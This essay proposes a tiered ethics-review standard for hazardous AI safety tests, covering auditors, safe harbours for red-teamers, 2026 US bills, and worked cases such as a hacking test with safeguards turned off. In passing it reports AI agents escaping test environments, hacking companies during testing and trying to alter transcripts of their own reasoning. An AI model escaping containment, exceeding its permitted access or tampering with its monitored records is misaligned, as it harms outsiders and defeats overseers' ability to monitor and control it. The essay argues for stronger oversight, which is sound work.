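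Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also promised to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by then. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor without a deadline or a veto can stop a test only by persuading someone inside the company.

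Conferences ask researchers about ethics when they submit a paper. By then the harmful outputs exist, so a conference can refuse to publish a study but can't prevent it. A checklist about human subjects also misses most of the danger, as the "not applicable" in *RedRFT* showed. Some researchers do more than the form requires. Feffer and colleagues tested only models that they had permission to attack, which narrowed their choice, and reproduced only as much of a harmful answer as they needed to show that it contained technical detail. Conferences would influence later studies, though not the one under review, if they made such practices a condition of publication.

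Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review comes closest to what hazardous AI research needs. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme describe the risks their project poses to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from several fields then works through the statement with them, and they receive the money only after completing the process. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, evaluated its first year with an AI grant programme. Every researcher who responded was willing to use the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project, though the sample was small and the true figure could be from 37% to 77%. These are the opinions of people who needed the panel's approval, and they don't show that the review prevented any harm. But the panel sees a project before it starts and considers people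 outside the study, which few other reviewers do. Because its power comes from withholding grants, it can't constrain a company that pays for its own research.

Biosafety committees can refuse laboratory work with dangerous organisms. When a model writes a plan for a virus, there is no organism for them to contain, and the new US pathogen policy exempts most purely computational work.

Government institutes have the technical knowledge that most committees lack, but little formal power. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has served as the federal government's voluntary testing ground, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 to establish voluntary federal reviews of the most capable new models. Private evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. Axios' *The people testing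 AI for danger can't keep up* reports complaints from some of them that they get days instead of weeks to study a model before release, and quotes Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, as saying "you have to stay on their good side". If these evaluators decline to run a hazardous test, the developer can still run it.

### Safe harbours for outside testers

Independent researchers who test released models have the opposite problem, because companies can stop their work too easily. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of this testing, including jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Researchers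 who fear losing access may study milder problems than the ones that worry them most.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who did good-faith research within published rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. In return, researchers would test only covered systems, avoid disrupting them, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across private data would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a role Meta and Anthropic had under their policies at the time.

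More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from a ban on bypassing digital locks. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that, according to an official, the request was outside the scope of that law and the refusal implied no view of the research. A few months later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

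In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs reward programmes for people who find software flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing that other organisations can adopt. CyberScoop compares it to the US Justice Department's policy of not seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. The comparison is a little generous, since a company can waive only its own claims. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would not protect anyone from prosecution, so it would not protect researchers who generate illegal images.

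A safe harbour also does not prevent a bad test. Researchers lose its protection only after they break the rules, and even those who follow the rules may produce something too dangerous to keep on a laptop. One version of the proposal does include prior review, with universities or nonprofits deciding which researchers get access and taking responsibility for any misuse traced to their access keys. The University of Michigan has already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. This review is the most useful part of the proposal for hazardous work, because the reviewer has no product to protect but would be accountable for misuse.

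### What the 2026 bills would add

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to verify its safety. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that the "voluntary" federal reviews already carry some weight.
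- The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. It would set safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

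The Hugging Face break-in clearly influenced the third proposal. In a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments".

Even so, the powers in these proposals mostly concern models, and a model can do damage while people are still testing whether it is safe. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, has argued that external release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could cause harm during training or internal tests. In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before internal use. An older bill from Senators Hawley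 and Blumenthal does not even require developers to tell the government before they train a model or use it internally, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

Testing earlier is sensible, but it means more hazardous tests. A government evaluator who runs a model without its safeguards to see what it can do creates the same hazard as a company's own test, so someone should review the government's test too. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule may do more for outsiders than its inspections, because it would presumably apply to an escape during testing and would give developers a reason to pay for containment.

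Whom a law covers also matters. The July version of FRONTIER applied to developers who had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It required annual independent audits only of those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Size is a reasonable way to find the companies with the most capable models, but it would miss a small team that downloads a strong model, trains away its refusals and keeps the result on a poorly protected server.

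### A standard in seven questions

No government, company or university has adopted the standard below. It is a synthesis of the tests from medicine and biology that still make sense for AI, with some conditions from computer security. A research team would answer these questions in writing before it starts:

1. **Is the output forbidden?** If the law bans making it, or making it would wrong a real person, the team stops here unless the law authorises this particular test and the test avoids the wrong.
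2. **Would a safer method do?** The team names the best harmless alternative and explains what the hazardous version would add.
3. **Which decision could the result change?** The team names the decision, the person who will make it and the result that would change their mind.
4. **Who consents?** The team lists everyone who faces a risk and marks those who have agreed to it on fair terms. Consent covers only the risk to the person who gives it.
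5. **What do outsiders risk?** For an escape, the target is close to zero. For a leak or a publication, the team estimates how much the material would add to what an attacker can already get.
6. **Who can stop the test?** At least one named person who doesn't need the result has the authority and the technical means to stop it at any hour. A serious alert pauses the test until someone shows that it was false.
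7. **What happens to the outputs?** The team lists every copy, names a person responsible for access, sets a deletion date and decides who may see the results.

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because a forbidden output ends the review at once and a good harmless alternative removes most of the later problems. But a team may have to answer the second and third questions together, because it cannot tell whether a safer method is good enough without knowing what decision the results will inform.

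Under Selgelid's principles for pathogen research, a project's strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. This standard allows that trade-off between benefit and risk, but a project must still pass the first and sixth questions. Nobody should run a test that can't be stopped, however important it is.

The answers determine how much review a project gets:

| Tier | When it applies | Who decides | Suggested time limit |
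|---|---|---|---|
| Standing approval | The outputs are lawful and add little to what the public can already get, testers face only mild distress, and the system can't act outside the test | A committee approves a protocol for a year, and the team works within it | None for each test |
| Committee review | The work deceives people, experiments on volunteers, risks lasting distress or could do limited harm to outsiders | A committee with relevant specialists and at least one member from outside the organisation | Ten working days |
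| Independent review with power to refuse | An escape or leak could do serious harm to outsiders that nobody could reliably reverse, or the law requires special authorisation | Reviewers whom the organisation neither chooses nor can dismiss | 30 days, and no answer means no |

Reviewers assign a project to the highest tier that any part of it reaches, and they assess related studies together so that nobody can avoid a tier by splitting the work. An approved project goes back for review if researchers switch to a more capable model, add a network connection or remove a safeguard. The time limits are guesses at how long a serious review takes while still producing a decision soon enough to be useful.

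Reviewers will need judgement mainly to decide what counts as "serious harm" and "what the public can already get". A reviewing body should therefore define both terms more precisely than the July 2026 pathogen policy defines its own, and publish its past decisions as examples.

In the United States, a compulsory version would need an act of Congress. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that courts would probably accept a licensing system for releasing AI models if it had proper procedural safeguards. They think a power to classify research findings would be much harder to defend. Courts presume that such restraints on speech are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Their analysis concerns model releases and research papers, not safety tests, but it suggests how to divide the third tier. The law could give reviewers power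 over how a test is run, including whether an agent runs and what it can reach. Limits on publication are legally safer as conditions of a grant or model access, which researchers accept in advance.

### Paid adults attacking a chatbot

Suppose a company pays 200 adults for two weeks to provoke a new chatbot into insults, hate speech and bad medical advice. The standard forbids none of this, provided the instructions exclude sexual content about children. The result can change a decision if the company has said what failure rate would delay the launch. The chatbot can't take actions, and an insult in a log gives an attacker nothing useful. The work therefore belongs under standing approval.

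Automated attacks can handle repeat checks and leave people to look for new weaknesses, but they don't remove the distress. Feffer and colleagues, who had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm themselves, point out that people who review the output of automated red-teaming are exposed to similar material as manual testers. The protocol should therefore give reviewers the same protections as testers, including full pay for anyone who stops. It should also require a supervisor to end sessions on schedule, since most testers in the South Korean study wanted to carry on.

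The approval would not cover everything called red-teaming. If the company brings in chemists to ask a model about nerve agents, correct answers become an information hazard, and the project needs at least committee review. If the chemists use a highly capable model that has no safeguards, and the model's answers could go well beyond public sources, the project needs independent review. Two projects that recruit with the same job advertisement can therefore belong in different tiers.

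A lone researcher who wants to test a released chatbot has no committee to review the work. A university or nonprofit could hold a standing approval and let outside testers work under it, much as Longpre and colleagues suggest for access. The company would get fewer surprises, and the researcher would get protection from lawsuits and advice about storing harmful outputs.

### A laboratory trial with novices

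A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, in which beginners tried to make a harmless virus with or without AI, should go to committee review because it is an experiment on volunteers and teaches them skills with some dangerous uses. The volunteers can consent to the laboratory risks, and a virus that can't spread on its own puts outsiders at very little risk.

Under the standard, the IRB and the biosafety committee that approved the trial would have reviewed it together with someone who understands AI models, because neither board normally considers what the models might tell participants. They could then have required a monitor that sends alerts without intervening, in case a volunteer asked about a far more dangerous virus.

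The third question is the hardest for this trial. The result could support a decision about safeguards, but the trial had too few participants. A committee should ask what is the smallest effect that would lead the company to change its safeguards, and then ask for enough participants to detect it. The committee could justifiably send the trial back for being too small, even though a larger one exposes more people, because an inconclusive trial takes up volunteers' time and may reassure people without good reason.

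Under the standard, a study that asks novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus could need stricter review than the laboratory trial, even though nobody enters a laboratory. The study belongs in the third tier if the model may produce plans that go beyond public sources.

### A hacking test with reduced safeguards

A company wants to know whether its most capable model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, so it turns off the classifiers that would block hacking. This test belongs in the third tier because a model that escaped could seriously harm people who didn't know about the test.

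Reviewers would first separate the safeguards that spoil the measurement from those, such as monitoring, that don't. Both OpenAI and Anthropic got this wrong. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during testing while running without the safety monitoring and classifiers used on the public versions. A reviewer who saw both companies' plans could have required monitoring in both.

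Monitoring should also not depend on one source. Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI said that the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to alter the transcripts of their own reasoning. Manning's colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Reviewers should therefore ask for alerts based on network traffic as well as on what the model writes, and for people on duty to read them.

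A safer method may exist but cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a test in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To run it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That suggestion fails the standard because it would use strangers' computers as test equipment. Twenty purchased flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as the biology trial, and buying them would put money into a market where hostile governments are also buyers. EquiStamp could instead use flaws that its staff have found and reported but not yet published, or plant new ones in private copies of software.

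For the sixth question, the person who can stop the test should not work for the team that needs the score. Restarting after a security failure should also require the reviewers' agreement. This second rule would have applied when OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. The reviewers might still have approved the restart, but they would have had a reason to ask every team what it knew.

A company could earn lighter review by reducing the danger. If the model runs on machines with no physical connection to any other network, and the team destroys any working exploits afterwards, a committee could approve the test. This gives developers a reason to build better containment, which a uniform rule would not.

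### A classifier for child abuse imagery

The first question largely decides this case. A company wants a filter that stops its image generator from producing sexual images of children, and the obvious way to train it is to make such images. The company has no exemption for doing so in the United States, and the British scheme for authorised testers is not yet in operation. No tier can approve what the law forbids, so the company's own ethics board cannot authorise the work.

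The company can still build much of the filter without making any images. For example, it can train the filter on written requests once lawyers have checked that the text itself is lawful. Working with disturbing requests could cause lasting distress, so a committee should review that work.

None of this shows how well the classifier recognises the real material. Where the law allows, the company could send the classifier to a hotline that already holds abuse images. The hotline would run it on its own machines and return only error rates. This creates no new images, and the company never sees the hotline's collection. But it uses images of real victims for a purpose they didn't choose, so it belongs in the third tier, with survivors' representatives among the reviewers.

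If British ministers authorise a tester to generate images, the same tier of review should still apply, because legal permission alone should not be enough. The reviewers would still have to refuse nearly any test that used a real child's likeness. For wholly synthetic images, they would ask whether the result could validate a harmless substitute that other developers could use. An authorised test is much easier to justify if it spares fifty other companies from running their own.

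### Attackers don't wait for approval

Developers can reasonably object that requiring seven answers delays defenders but not criminals, and that someone may exploit the flaw during any week a defender spends waiting. Review also takes time from outside testers, who have little to spare if they now get only days with a new model.

The objection is strongest for models that are already public. A team that discovers an attack in progress should respond first and report to the reviewers within a few days, just as doctors may treat an unconscious patient without waiting for consent. Review would not delay most ordinary red-teaming, because that work would have standing approval.

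The objection that review delays testing is weaker for a model that nobody has released. The public can't attack such a model, so delaying its testing and release together doesn't increase people's exposure to it, though they wait longer for its benefits. The developer can also submit the test plan for review while the model is still in training.

The invented hacking-style numbers from the discussion of benefit show how much delay is worth accepting. In that example, a harmful test prevented 100 injuries on average, and the chance of an escape added 20. Suppose the 100 would be spread evenly over the following year, and review halves the chance of an escape. A 30-day review would then prevent 10 injuries, but the delay would allow about 8, so the review would be barely worthwhile. A 90-day review, the normal limit for the new US pathogen body, would allow about 25. The longer review would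 be worthwhile if an escape could do enough harm, but the example supports a firm deadline in most cases. Mark and Scher have a similar worry about AI regulation in general, that administrative procedure may be too slow for the technology.

Accidents also cause delay. Gioino reports that in September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. A month of review before the first test would not obviously have delayed the company longer than the two pauses did.

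### The evidence that ethics review works

Critics of IRBs are right that there is little evidence on whether the boards protect anyone. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of American boards, which mostly described how boards work and how much their decisions vary. The University of Zurich's ethics committee gave its researchers sound advice about the Reddit experiment, but the researchers ignored it.

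That example supports giving reviewers the power to refuse, but it doesn't answer the general objection that it would be strange to copy an institution across a whole industry without knowing whether it works. The evidence could be thin even if review works, because serious accidents are rare and nobody can observe the ones a committee prevented. Still, while the evidence is thin, the burden of review should be light where little is at stake, so the standard puts most work in the lowest tier.

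The standard could also produce better evidence of whether review works than IRBs have. Teams would record in advance which decision a test might change and how likely an escape was, so anyone could later compare these forecasts with what happened. Reviewers could count near misses, such as an agent that reached the internet without doing damage, because they are common enough to measure. They could send some proposals to two committees, without telling either, to see how often the committees agree. They could also assign borderline projects at random to standing approval or committee review. If the committees had changed nothing after a few years, the second tier should be dropped.

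Reviewing a test is easier than certifying that a model is safe. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework with severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these depend on methods that don't exist yet. That is a serious problem for certification, but a reviewer of a test doesn't need new science to check whether the monitor is on, who is on call at night and how many copies of a file exist, and those were among the things that went wrong in 2026.

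### Friendly reviewers

A company that chooses its own reviewers can choose lenient ones. Longpre and colleagues cite long-standing evidence of conflicts of interest when clients select their auditors. A reviewer who refuses too many tests may not get the next contract, so the company can influence reviews without bribing anyone or asking for a particular answer.

Anthropic's draft bill for Congress deals with only part of this. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment. AI companies could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. That would rule out a bonus for a good report, but evaluators could still hope to be hired again. The government could block a model only if it posed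 an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have fallen well short of that threshold.

A better arrangement is for companies to pay into a common fund and for an outside body to assign reviewers by lot from a qualified pool, for fixed terms. The body would publish how often each reviewer refuses, with reasons where secrecy permits. The six companies that must soon hire auditors could do this voluntarily by asking a university or a standards organisation to assign the reviewers. The coalition that wrote to the Senate would consider a voluntary scheme inadequate because a company could withdraw after a refusal it dislikes, and for the third tier the coalition is right.

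Government evaluators would have this problem too. People who work inside a company every day may come to see its staff as colleagues, and a government may want the military or economic advantages of a capable model. Random assignment and regular rotation would help here as well. Many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for the companies that build them, or hope to. Excluding them all would leave the pool of reviewers with too little expertise, so reviewers should declare their interests and stand aside from cases that involve a recent employer.

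Independent reviewers can also be too strict, since the public will blame them if a test's harmful outputs escape but will probably never hear about a useful test they refused. Developers should therefore be able to appeal to a second panel, and the published record should include refusals that later looked mistaken.
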